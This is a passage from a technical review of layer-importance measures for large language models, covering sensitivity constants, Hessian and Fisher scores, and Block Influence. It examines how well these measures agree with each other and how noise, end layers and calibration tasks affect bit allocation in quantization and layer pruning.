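Each constant $\alpha_l$ depends on the model but not on the quantization method, so it can be used as an importance score. If matrix A has an $\alpha$ of 20, matrix B has an $\alpha$ of 5, and $t^2$ is 0.01 for both, quantizing A raises perplexity by 0.2 and quantizing B raises it by 0.05. Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding step and so quadruples $t^2$. B can therefore use one bit fewer than A and raise perplexity by about the same amount.

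The formula comes from a Taylor expansion. If $\Delta$ is the error in all the weights together, $g$ the gradient of perplexity and $H$ its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, then

$$\text{PPL}(W+\Delta) \approx \text{PPL}(W) + g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta.$$

Three conditions reduce this to a weighted sum:

- The trained weights are at a local minimum of perplexity, so $g$ is zero. If they are not, it is enough that the quantization errors average to zero.
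- Perplexity is smooth near the trained weights, so the remaining terms are negligible for small errors.
- Once each matrix's weights are rescaled by the matrix's overall size, $H$ is close to diagonal, with a single value $z_l$ for each matrix. The last term then becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_l z_l t_l^2$, and $\alpha_l$ is $z_l/2$.

Taken literally, the third condition means that errors in different matrices don't interact and that every weight within a matrix matters equally, although other researchers find that a few rows and columns matter far more than the rest. The approximation can still work if the errors are random and spread evenly, because the interactions then tend to cancel and only the average curvature matters. Malinovskii and colleagues make this more likely by randomly rotating the weights before rounding them. Methods such as GPTQ shape their errors to partly cancel in the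 layer's output, and Malinovskii and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't directly apply to that kind of optimization.

To estimate $\alpha_l$, they add random noise to one matrix at 15 strengths, measure perplexity at each, and fit a line to the rise in perplexity against $t^2$. They then choose the number of bits for each matrix that minimizes the predicted total. The table compares this with giving every matrix the same number of bits in Llama-3.1-8B, whose intact perplexity is 5.61. The constants here come from a version that uses KL divergence on random tokens instead of perplexity on real text.

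| Average bits | Same bits everywhere | Bits chosen using α |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 7.11 | 6.39 |
| about 4.0 | 6.02 | 5.91 |
| about 4.25 | 5.91 | 5.83 |

Using the scores at 3.25 bits removed about half of the damage, which shows that they help identify which matrices matter. The predicted perplexities were close to the measured ones above about 3 bits but diverged below that, where the errors are no longer small.

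### Hessian proxies

Estimating every $\alpha_l$ requires running the model many times, so many methods use a score based on curvature, which takes less compute. These scores differ in which error they estimate.

The simplest measure uses only a matrix's inputs. Harma and colleagues put these inputs in a matrix $X$, with one row for each token, and compute $X^\top X$. They use its diagonal, which contains the sum of squared inputs for each column of the weight matrix. If two tokens have inputs (10, 1) and (8, 2), the diagonal entries are 164 and 5. A rounding error in the first column of the weight matrix therefore adds about 33 times as much squared error to the output as the same rounding error in the second.

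The trace, or sum of the diagonal, is 169, the total squared length of the inputs. It can estimate the error at the matrix's own output, but it has no information about later layers. With pre-normalization, the trace may also vary little with depth, because many matrices receive rescaled inputs. Harma and colleagues use the diagonal only to compare columns within a matrix, and compare matrices by the error at the model's output.

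The trace of a Hessian can take later layers into account. If the errors in a matrix's weights are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected rise in the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

because the terms that pair different weights average to zero. Under the same assumption, and with perplexity as the loss, $\alpha_l$ equals $\|W_l\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_l)/(2d_l)$ for a matrix with $d_l$ weights. The full Hessian is too large to compute, but its trace isn't hard to estimate. Multiplying $H$ on both sides by a vector of random +1s and −1s gives the trace on average.

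A layer's Hessian trace depends on the loss whose curvature it measures. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* uses the mismatch in each layer's own attention, so its trace is a local score. In Mistral-7B this trace rises 381-fold from layer 0 to layer 31, whereas Harma and colleagues, who measured error at the final output, found early layers to be the most sensitive. Layer 0's low local score helps explain why six of its seven matrices ended up at 2 bits.

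Even a crude correction for depth can help. When only GPT-2's attention matrices were quantized, to an average of 3 bits, using the local trace to choose how many bits each layer got gave a perplexity of 86.4. Multiplying each layer's score by the number of layers the error still had to pass through lowered perplexity to 43.9. However, giving every layer 3 bits did better than either method, with a perplexity of 38.4.

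### Sensitivity changes when the other layers are quantized

Most scores measure the effect of changing one layer in an otherwise intact model, but a compressed model has errors everywhere. As an invented example, suppose the loss rises by $2x^2 + (1 + 5z^2)\,y^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the errors in two layers and $z$ is the error in the rest of the model. The first layer is twice as sensitive as the second when the rest of the model is intact ($z = 0$), but the second is three times as sensitive as the first when $z = 1$.

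In *ScaleBITS*, Li, Chou and colleagues (2026) quantized a model, restored one layer at a time to higher precision, and recorded how much the loss changed. Then they tried to predict these changes by multiplying the gradient of the loss by the change in the layer's weights. Gradients from the quantized model ranked the layers correctly but overestimated the changes. Gradients from the full-precision model gave no meaningful ranking.

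The comparison is somewhat unfair to the full-precision model. Training drives that model's gradient towards zero, so a score that uses only the gradient is less informative there, even if quantization has not changed the layers' true sensitivities. The comparison does show that a gradient score is much more useful when it comes from the quantized model, where the gradient is no longer near zero. A Hessian score from the full-precision model might not fail as badly as the gradient score did.

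The gradient also reveals more than the inputs alone. For the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix, the score of Li and colleagues is

$$s_{ij} = |g_i|\,|x_j|\,|\Delta W_{ij}|,$$

where $x_j$ is the input to column $j$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to output $i$. Scores based on $X^\top X$ include the inputs but not $g_i$, which carries the effect of all the later layers. In Gemma-2-9B, Li and colleagues found that sensitive weights cluster in a few rows as well as a few columns, a pattern that scores based only on inputs would miss.

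ScaleBITS updates the scores repeatedly as it changes the number of bits in small blocks of weights. In LLaMA-3-8B with 3 bits everywhere, the second layer and the last layer were by far the most sensitive. After ScaleBITS had moved bits towards the sensitive blocks, the layers were much more alike in sensitivity. A ranking of this kind therefore describes a particular quantized model, and using the ranking to assign bits changes the ranking. At about 2.1 bits per weight, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of around 5,000 with plain rounding and 7.49 with ScaleBITS using the same rounding method. The unquantized model had a perplexity of 5.12.

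### The number of bits can matter more than the layer

At very low precision, the number of bits can matter more than which layer receives them, as in the GPT-2 result above, where uniform 3-bit storage beat allocating bits by layer ranking. If the average is exactly 3 bits and some layers get more, at least one must get 2 or fewer. GPT-2's perplexity was 5,138 with every layer at 2 bits, and *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* argues that even one 2-bit layer can dominate the damage. A weighted sum of small errors cannot represent such an abrupt increase in damage.

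The kind of matrix can also matter more than its depth. The same researchers quantized only the feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 and measured the KL divergence at the output for each matrix at each bit width. The best allocation according to these measurements was the same in every layer, with more bits for the first feed-forward matrix than for the second. At an average of 3 bits, it gave a perplexity of 46.2, compared with 53.7 for a uniform 3 bits and 120.7 for an allocation based on the Hessian trace. Yet when Basu and colleagues compressed the same model much more severely, the first feed-forward matrix of layer 0 was by far the most sensitive component, so differences between layers that are decisive under severe compression may hardly matter when compression is mild.

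The researchers turned this into a rule for Mistral-7B that assigns bits by matrix type, regardless of depth. They compared this rule with the Hessian trace, giving every matrix at least 3 bits. The intact model's perplexity is 6.64.

| Average bits | Hessian trace | Kind of matrix | Same bits everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 9.71 | 9.71 | 9.71 |
| 3.5 | 7.51 | 7.88 | |
| 4.0 | | | 6.94 |
| 4.5 | 7.16 | 6.93 | |

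The Hessian trace did better than the simple rule at 3.5 bits and worse at 4.5. But at 4.5 bits neither was a real improvement on 4 bits everywhere, despite using half a bit more per weight. The available settings were 3, 4, 8 and 16 bits, so keeping seven eighths of the weights at 4 bits and raising the rest to 8 would also have averaged 4.5. That would probably have done at least as well as 4 bits everywhere, whichever matrices got the extra bits.

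## How closely do different measures agree on the same model?

The measures covered so far often rank the layers of one model differently. Scores that take little compute tend to correlate at about 0.5 or less with the damage from removing or altering a layer. Some pairs of measures agree much more closely, and others give nearly opposite rankings.

### Published correlations

Hinostroza and colleagues compared BI with the change in accuracy after they removed a layer, and Basu and colleagues compared their error ratio ρ with the rise in perplexity. Three other studies made less familiar comparisons:

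- Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, compared the cosine similarity of a layer's input and output with its Fisher score, which measures how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in the layer's weights.
- Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026), in *DepthKV*, discarded part of one layer's KV cache at a time. The cache stores what attention needs from earlier tokens. They compared the loss in summary quality with several statistics of the hidden states.
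- Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, gave models text with typos and similar errors. They compared where the hidden states changed most with where restoring them helped most.

| Study | Model | Measures | Layers left out | Correlation | Sign if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinostroza and colleagues | Pythia | BI, accuracy change | First two, last two | R = −0.46 | − |
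| | Mistral | Same | Same | R = −0.23 | − |
| | OLMo | Same | Same | R = −0.15 | − |
| Basu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | Distance of ρ from 1, perplexity rise | One untestable layer | Spearman 0.46 | + |
| | Mistral-7B | Same | None reported | Spearman 0.12 | + |
| | Mistral-7B | Relative size of update, perplexity rise | None reported | Spearman 0.48 | + |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Cosine similarity, Fisher score | None reported | Spearman −0.86 to −0.89 | − |
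| | Llama-3.2-1B | Same | None reported | Spearman −0.76 to −0.82 | − |
| Dehghanighobadi and Fischer | Gemma (7B) | DiME, loss in summary quality | First | Spearman 0.46 to 0.53 | No prediction |
| | Gemma (7B) | InfoNCE, loss in summary quality | First | Spearman −0.03 to −0.42 | No prediction |
| Labiosa and colleagues | Phi-3.5 | Divergence, benefit of restoring | None reported | Spearman −0.88 | + |
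| | Llama-3-8B | Same | None reported | Spearman −0.72 | + |

A negative value means agreement in some rows and disagreement in others. BI is high for a layer that changes its input a lot, and the accuracy change is negative when accuracy falls, so the correlation is negative if removing high-BI layers lowers accuracy the most. Pythia's −0.46 is therefore moderate agreement, and OLMo's −0.15 is very little. The values for Fisher scores are negative because cosine similarity is high for a layer that changes its input only slightly. In the last two rows, both measures are supposed to be high for the layers responsible for an error, so −0.88 is strong disagreement.

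### Block Influence and accuracy

Each correlation between BI and accuracy uses 280 points, from 28 middle layers on ten datasets. If R is the Pearson correlation, BI accounts for about 21% of the variation in accuracy change in Pythia (0.46 squared), 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo.

Some of the remaining variation has causes other than a failure of BI. A layer's BI is nearly the same on every dataset, while the effect of removing the layer varies a lot, so no score that ignores the task could fit all 280 points. In addition, Hinostroza and colleagues computed BI over every token of long sequences made by joining many examples, but measured accuracy one example at a time. A few extreme layers can also have a large effect on R. OLMo's layer 16, which has a very low BI but a large effect on accuracy, supplies ten points that weaken the correlation.

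BI gave layers the wrong exact rank 93.8% of the time. A random order of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time on average, or 27 times out of 28. Three models, ten datasets and 28 layers make 840 placements, so BI got about 52 right, and a random order would get about 30. Exact rank is a strict test because swapping two layers of nearly equal importance counts as two errors.

Hinostroza and colleagues classed 53.6% of the placements as substantial errors. Whether this is better than chance depends on how large an error they counted as substantial. A random order would put 77% of the layers more than three places from their correct rank, and 54% more than seven places away.

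### Block Influence, ρ and a blend of the two

Basu and colleagues rank layers by $|\rho - 1|$ and remove those with the lowest values. They reason that a layer with a ρ of 1, which leaves the relative error unchanged, may be doing little, but they acknowledge that such a layer could still transform its input.

When Basu and colleagues used each score to pick eight layers to remove from LLaMA-2-7B, the two sets had no layers in common. BI gave layers 21 and 23 to 29, while the ρ score gave layers 7, 9 to 14, and 30. Two random sets of eight layers would share two on average, and none about 7% of the time. The lack of overlap is therefore only weak evidence that the two scores are opposed, but it is clear that they don't identify the same redundant layers.

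Perplexity was 14.6 when the model skipped the eight layers selected using the ρ score, and 23.8 when it skipped the eight selected using BI. The table gives figures from a separate run in which the layers were deleted from the model. Accuracy is the average over four benchmarks.

| Layers deleted | Chosen by | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 5.47 | 72.3% |
| 4 | ρ | 8.63 | 65.1% |
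| 4 | BI | 8.77 | 68.2% |
| 8 | ρ | 16.2 | 58.3% |
| 8 | BI | 25.3 | 59.9% |
| 8 | Equal blend | 14.2 | 60.0% |

Choosing four layers to delete by the ρ score gave slightly better perplexity, but choosing them by BI preserved 3.1 points more accuracy. Which score is better therefore depends on whether the pruned model is judged by perplexity or accuracy. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise concludes from pruning experiments that a layer's apparent role depends heavily on the metric.

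The blend rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. Six of the eight layers it chose come from the ρ list and two from the BI list. Removing these layers gave the lowest perplexity, perhaps because they are spread over the middle and the end of the model. But blending didn't always help. With four layers to remove, the equal blend chose the same layers as the ρ score, and a blend with three quarters of the weight on BI gave a perplexity of 9.74, worse than either score alone.

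The better score also depends on the model. With four layers removed from Mistral-7B, BI gave a perplexity of 8.2 and an accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 9.0 and 70.5% for the ρ score. The blend was in between, at 8.4 and 71.8%. On Qwen3.5-2B, the ρ score had the lower perplexity, 33.4 compared with 46.2 for BI. The blend is a hedge for someone who doesn't know which score suits a model. *SimDiff* (2026) also combines several scores, using cosine similarity together with two measures of how a layer transforms its input. Cosine similarity alone sometimes led to a collapse in performance.

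The ρ score had a correlation of 0.46 with the rise in perplexity from ablating a single layer on LLaMA-2-7B, but only 0.12 on Mistral-7B. The correlation for BI was not statistically significant on either model. Yet BI chose the better four layers to prune on Mistral-7B, which is possible because pruning uses only the bottom of the ranking. The relative size of the update had a correlation of 0.48 with the rise in perplexity on Mistral-7B. It may have done better than BI because it includes changes in length, which BI ignores, but one model is little evidence.

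### Sensitivity, removal and fine-tuning

BI agrees much better with the Fisher score than with removal damage. To compute a layer's Fisher score, Pang and colleagues take the derivative of the log-probability of the correct answer with respect to each weight in the layer. They square these derivatives and average them over the layer's $d_l$ weights and $N$ examples:

$$I_l = \frac{1}{N d_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y_i \mid x_i)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2.$$

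Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its answer and $\theta_j$ a weight in layer $l$. A high score means that small changes to the layer's weights have a large effect on the probability of the answer. Across four models, the score's correlation with cosine similarity was between −0.76 and −0.91 on mathematics and programming data.

The p-values reported for Llama-3.2-1B are too small. They match a model with 32 layers, but Llama-3.2-1B has 16. With 16 layers, a correlation of −0.82 has a p-value of about 0.0001, not 0.00000001. A correlation that strong would still rarely arise by chance.

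Pang and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that the Fisher score of layer $l$ is at least $A_l(1 - s_l)$, where $s_l$ is the cosine similarity. This bound alone does not explain the agreement, because $A_l$ can differ between layers. For example, if one layer has $1 - s_l = 0.3$ and $A_l = 1$, and another has $1 - s_l = 0.1$ and $A_l = 10$, their lower bounds are 0.3 and 1, which reverses the ranking given by $1 - s_l$. A shared trend is a more likely explanation. Fisher scores are high in early layers, fall with depth and rise again at the end, and BI follows much the same curve.

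In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026), Abbes, Islah and colleagues found that Fisher scores in transformers rise with the damage from removing a layer. It might seem that BI, which tracks the Fisher score, should then track removal damage too. But correlations do not carry over in this way. If measure A has a correlation of 0.85 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.5 with C, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere in the range

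$$0.85 \times 0.5 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.85^2)(1-0.5^2)} = 0.425 \pm 0.456,$$

which runs from −0.03 to 0.88. The weak correlations between BI and accuracy change are therefore compatible with the strong ones between BI and the Fisher score.

Abbes and colleagues mainly asked whether fine-tuning changes the same layers that a model depends on. They fine-tuned models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, and scored each layer by the size of its update. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, this score correlated negatively with the damage from removing the layer. Removing early layers did the most harm, but fine-tuning changed late layers most. The correlation was close to zero in two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Fine-tuning all the weights gave correlations with the same sign as LoRA wherever they tried it, so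 LoRA itself is not the cause.

Their explanation uses the curvature of the loss. For a layer with a single weight $\theta$ and curvature $H$, setting the weight to zero raises the loss by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}H\theta^2$, and fine-tuning on a new task with gradient $g$ moves the weight by roughly $g/H$. If $\theta$ and $g$ are both 1, removing a layer with a curvature of 10 raises the loss by 5, and fine-tuning moves its weight by 0.1. With a curvature of 1, the loss rises by 0.5 and the weight moves by 1. Higher curvature increases the damage from removal but reduces the movement in fine-tuning, so the two rankings are reversed. The argument is only approximate, because the formulas are for small changes and removing a layer is a large one.

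Among the other scores, those based on gradients or on the size of a layer's update agreed better with the damage from removing a layer, while activation size agreed better with the fine-tuning changes.

Even two measures of the same property can support opposite conclusions about which layers matter most. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer tested how stable a layer's hidden states are when 10% of a text's words are removed. Their DiME score is one minus the cosine similarity between the states with and without those words, so it is high when the states are unstable. InfoNCE is low when the two versions of a text have similar states that also differ from the states for other texts. When Gemma summarized medical papers, DiME correlated positively with the damage from pruning a layer's cache, which suggests that unstable layers matter more. InfoNCE correlated negatively with that damage, and Dehghanighobadi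 and Fischer conclude from results like these that stable layers matter more. Both patterns can occur together if the important layers also separate different texts more strongly, since only InfoNCE measures that separation.

The correlation also depended on where in the layer the measurement was taken. For InfoNCE, it was −0.42 at the input to the attention sublayer but −0.03 at the output of the feed-forward sublayer. The study covered six statistics at four points in each layer, on three models and four datasets. With so many combinations, some correlations would appear significant by chance, so a single strong one is weak evidence for a measure.

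### Where errors appear and where repairs work

Labiosa and colleagues studied why a model that solves a problem may fail when the text contains typos. They computed two scores for each layer:

- Divergence is one minus the cosine similarity between the average hidden states for the clean and corrupted text.
- Recovery comes from activation patching. They inserted the hidden state from the clean text at one layer while the model processed the corrupted text, and counted how many of the failed problems it now solved.

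It would be natural to expect the most recovery where divergence is greatest. Instead, the correlation was −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3-8B.

These two models passed a validity check. Patching every layer at once should repair nearly all the failures, so Labiosa and colleagues required it to repair at least 80%. It repaired 100% in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama-3-8B. Three other models failed the check, with correlations of −0.75 for Mistral, +0.39 for Gemma-2-9B and +0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B.

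In Llama-3-8B, divergence is greatest in late layers because the effect of a typo grows as it passes through the model. Restoring an early layer gives all the later ones a better input, so recovery is greatest near the start. The result for Phi-3.5 is more puzzling, because Labiosa and colleagues report high divergence in its early layers, which is also where patching helps most. A sharp peak at the very start followed by a slow rise would reconcile this with the rank correlation, which doesn't depend on the height of the peak.

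The correlations are less certain than they look because neighbouring layers have similar scores. Labiosa and colleagues estimate that a model's layers amount to only three to five independent observations. Two unrelated measures would rank three observations in exactly opposite orders one time in six, and five observations one time in 120. Labiosa and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 from a method that allows for the similarity between neighbouring layers, but such small values are hard to justify with so few observations. Also, any score that rises steadily with depth will have a strong negative correlation with any score that falls steadily, even if neither contains useful information about individual layers.

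Neither score reliably predicted where repairing the model would help. Labiosa and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters, each covering about five layers, to correct for the corrupted text. On the three models with usable results, adapters in layers 0 to 4, where patching worked well, lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 points. Some adapters in slightly later layers lowered it by more than 6 points, while those in the last layers raised it by 0.2 to 1.1 points. They argue this is because patching inserts exactly the right hidden state, whereas an adapter alters every input, including clean ones, and an early change affects all later layers.

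### How the end layers affect a correlation

The first and last layers can inflate the correlation between two measures. In a hypothetical eight-layer model, for example, the measures could agree on layers 0 and 7 and be unrelated on layers 1 through 6, yet still correlate across all eight layers.

| Layer | BI | Rank by BI | Perplexity rise | Rank by rise | Difference d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
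| 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.8 | 6 | −3 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 4 | 1.4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.3 | 8 | −3 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 6 | 2.0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 7 | 0.5 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 8 | 1.1 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 36. For all eight layers, Spearman's rho is 1 − 216/504 = 0.57. For the six middle layers, the sum is the same, but rho is 1 − 216/210 = −0.03. The Pearson correlation, which uses the values instead of the ranks, falls further, from 0.84 to −0.05.

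The effect is smaller in a deeper model but doesn't disappear. If two measures of a 32-layer model rank the same four layers highest, in the same order, and their rankings of the other 28 layers are unrelated, rho will be about 0.33.

The same arithmetic gives a rough correction for published results. The correlation of 0.46 between the ρ score and removal damage on LLaMA-2-7B includes layers 0 and 1, both of which are catastrophic to remove. If these layers hold the top two places in both rankings, the correlation for the other 29 is 0.34, with a p-value of about 0.07 instead of 0.01. The agreement between cosine similarity and the Fisher score is more robust. Leaving out four end layers that matched perfectly would only reduce a correlation of 0.89 to 0.84 in Llama-3-8B, but it would reduce 0.76 to 0.43 in Llama-3.2-1B, which has half as many layers. (These are the sizes of the correlations,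 without their minus signs.)

End layers can also exaggerate disagreement between measures. Abbes and colleagues found that layer 0 accounted for about 62% of the total removal damage in transformers, while fine-tuning mostly changed late layers. When they left out layer 0, the correlation between removal damage and fine-tuning changes moved towards zero, but it stayed negative in every transformer up to 14 billion parameters.

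### How much of the disagreement is sampling noise?

Removal damage is an estimate, so even a perfect measure would not match it exactly. If a model answers a share $p$ of $N$ questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Basu and colleagues used 1,200 questions, 300 from each of four benchmarks, so at 67% accuracy the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. For the difference between two models tested on separate sets of 1,200 questions, it would be 1.9 points.

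Their models answered the same questions, which removes some of the noise. Let $f$ be the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, and $d$ the difference in accuracy. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f - d^2}{N}}.$$

If $f$ is between 15% and 20%, a plausible guess for two pruned versions of one model, the standard error is 1.1 to 1.3 points. BI's 3.1-point lead with four layers deleted is more than twice that, so it is probably real. Its two 1.6-point leads, one with eight layers deleted and one on Mistral-7B, could easily be due to chance. The blend's 0.1-point lead over BI is far too small to count as an advantage.

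The same formula shows why exact ranks are unreliable. Suppose an experimenter removes each of two layers separately, tests both altered models on the same 500 questions, and finds that one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of them. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then 1.4 percentage points. If removing one layer really lowers accuracy by half a point more than removing the other, the test will rank the two layers in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a point would take 16,000 questions.

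Noise also weakens correlations. If the true damage varies between layers with standard deviation $S$, and the noise has standard deviation $E$, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2 + E^2}}.$$

When the noise is as large as the real differences, even a perfect measure will have a correlation of only 0.71. Leaving out the end layers makes this more likely, because the remaining layers differ less from one another.

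Noise alone could reduce a perfect correlation to 0.46, as in Pythia, only if it were about 1.9 times as large as the real differences between layers. It would have to be 6.6 times as large to produce OLMo's 0.15. Noise that large is very unlikely. When Hinostroza and colleagues varied the amount of data on LLaMA-3-8B, the accuracy-based scores from about 500 samples were close to those from 3,000 and identified the same layers as important. Most of the disagreement between BI and accuracy must therefore have other causes, such as differences between tasks and the effects of later layers.

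Dehghanighobadi and Fischer tested whether the layers differ by more than chance. They shuffled the layer labels of their results 10,000 times for each of three models on four datasets, and no shuffled version had as much variation between layers as the real data. The layers are therefore not all equally sensitive to cache pruning. However, a single very sensitive layer would be enough to produce that result, so the test provides little evidence about how the other layers rank.

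An experimenter can check how reliable the ranking is by ranking the layers twice, using separate halves of the questions. If the damage scores from the two halves have a correlation of 0.6, the standard correction for combining them gives the full set a reliability of 2 × 0.6/1.6 = 0.75. Any other measure could then be expected to correlate with the full-set scores at no more than the square root of 0.75, about 0.87.

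## Does the ranking change with the task and the calibration text?

Rankings based on damage to the model's output can change a lot with the task, while BI gives nearly the same order on any text. Rankings for two reasoning tasks can disagree with each other as much as either disagrees with the perplexity ranking, so the split is not simply between predicting text and reasoning. Some of the apparent change comes from noise and from how each benchmark is scored.

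### One layer, several tasks

To compare tasks, Hinostroza and colleagues score a layer by how much of the model's accuracy above guessing disappears without it. If $A$ is the intact model's accuracy, $A_{-l}$ its accuracy without layer $l$, and $r$ the accuracy of guessing, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - r,\, 0)}{A - r}.$$

Suppose removing a layer lowers accuracy from 75% to 65% on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy above guessing falls from 50 points to 40, a loss of one fifth, so the layer scores 0.2. The score is negative if accuracy rises.

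Removing OLMo's layer 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems, but by only about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks. Removing Mistral's layer 23 raised accuracy by about 25% on MathInstruct and lowered it by about 6% on CodeAlpaca. BI showed no such contrasts between tasks.

The formula exaggerates small changes on tasks that the intact model does badly on. A drop of two points scores 0.04 if the model starts at 75%, but 0.4 if it starts at 30%. A layer can therefore look more important on a hard task than on an easy one, even when removing it loses the same number of correct answers.

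### Perplexity, mathematics and science

In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ranked the layers of LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by rounding one layer at a time to 3 bits. They produced three rankings, using 64 samples for each measurement: one from the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text, one from the rise in loss on the reference answers to GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and one from the rise in loss on the reference answers to ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The table gives Kendall's tau between the rankings.

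| Model | Rankings compared | All layers | Without the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Perplexity and mathematics | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| | Perplexity and science | −0.20 | −0.28 |
| | Mathematics and science | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity and mathematics | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| | Perplexity and science | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| | Mathematics and science | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The final column is calculated from the published values. The last layer ranks first on all three measures in both models, so it adds agreement to every comparison. Excluding it from the rankings for a model with $n$ layers changes $\tau$ to $(n\tau - 2)/(n - 2)$.

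The perplexity ranking did not predict the mathematics ranking, a mismatch that Wang and colleagues call the "Perplexity Illusion". The science ranking predicted it hardly any better. The strongest agreement in the table is between perplexity and science on Qwen, with a tau of 0.38. For unrelated rankings of about 30 layers, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so this is the only value for the full models that clearly differs from chance.

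Wang and colleagues also compare the eight most sensitive layers on each measure. In LLaMA-3-8B, mathematics and science share four of the eight, which they interpret as a sign of a common "reasoning subnetwork". One of the four is the last layer. Without it, the lists share three of seven layers, and two random lists of seven would share at least three about 17% of the time. In Qwen, the top seven layers for mathematics and for science share only two, the last layer and layer 21.

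They add that the layers important for reasoning are mostly in the middle. This fits LLaMA-3-8B, where layers 10 to 14 are all in the top eight for mathematics. In Qwen, however, the top seven for mathematics are layers 2, 3, 5, 11, 14, 21 and 27, which are spread across the whole model.

Noise may explain part of the disagreement. Rounding a layer of LLaMA-3-8B lowered the science loss in 24 of 32 cases and the mathematics loss in 10. Wang and colleagues suggest that mild rounding may act as a regularizer, but 64 science answers contain few tokens, so many of these changes could also be due to chance. Because noise weakens correlations, a tau near zero doesn't show that the two tasks use different layers.

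Wang and colleagues then used the rankings to distribute an average of 3.5 bits per weight in LLaMA-3-8B. These results all use Wikipedia text to calibrate the rounding:

| How layers received bits | GSM8K accuracy | Average of seven tasks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 49.8% | 70.9% | 7.25 |
| Perplexity ranking | 23.1% | 63.3% | 9.14 |
| At random | 30.6% | 65.4% | 8.97 |
| 70% mathematics, 30% perplexity | 33.7% | 66.8% | 8.59 |

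The perplexity ranking did worse than random choice on mathematics, as the argument predicts. But it did no better than random choice on perplexity, where it should have had the advantage, so the difference between tasks can't be the only cause. Another may be the simple rule that gave extra bits to the top-ranked layers. The mathematics-weighted scores were instead used in a procedure that minimized the predicted total damage.

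### Which layers look removable

The calibration setting also affects which layers pruning removes. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared two settings on three models with about 8 billion parameters. The first scored layers by perplexity on C4, a collection of web pages. The second scored them by task likelihood margin, which measures how strongly the model prefers right answers to wrong ones, on training questions from several commonsense benchmarks. Pruning by perplexity tended to remove a contiguous run of middle-to-late layers, while pruning by the margin removed layers that were more scattered.

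The next table shows the effect of removing the layers with the lowest individual scores. Perplexity is averaged over three texts and accuracy over six benchmarks. The intact models had perplexities of 10 to 16 and accuracies of 74 to 76%.

| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity: chosen by perplexity | Perplexity: chosen by margin | Accuracy: chosen by perplexity | Accuracy: chosen by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
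| LLaMA-3-8B | 7 | 19.4 | 40.8 | 55.5% | 58.0% |
| | 9 | 28.5 | 139 | 54.8% | 52.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7 | 21.0 | 166 | 59.3% | 62.5% |
| | 9 | 28.2 | 1,006 | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 25.4 | 7,165 | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| | 9 | 32.4 | 54,071 | 54.7% | 53.3% |

Choosing layers by the margin gave a perplexity 2 to 1,700 times as high, but accuracy never differed by more than 3.5 points, and each setting had the higher accuracy in three of the six comparisons. Even the Qwen model with a perplexity of 54,071 scored well above the 37.5% expected from guessing, so it kept some of its ability to choose between answers even though its ability to predict text had collapsed.

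Kim and colleagues changed the measure and the text together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. They also used only one random seed, and changing the method of searching for a set of layers changed accuracy about as much as changing the setting did.

The average accuracies hide a pattern that also appears in a study of a different score. Jo, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models*, apply the model's output step to the hidden states before and after each layer. This gives two sets of probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice question. They then compare the entropy of the two sets, which is low when the model strongly favours one option. One version of their score is the share of $N$ questions on which the layer lowers the entropy:

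$$\text{DDF}_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[H_l^{(n)} < H_{l-1}^{(n)}\big].$$

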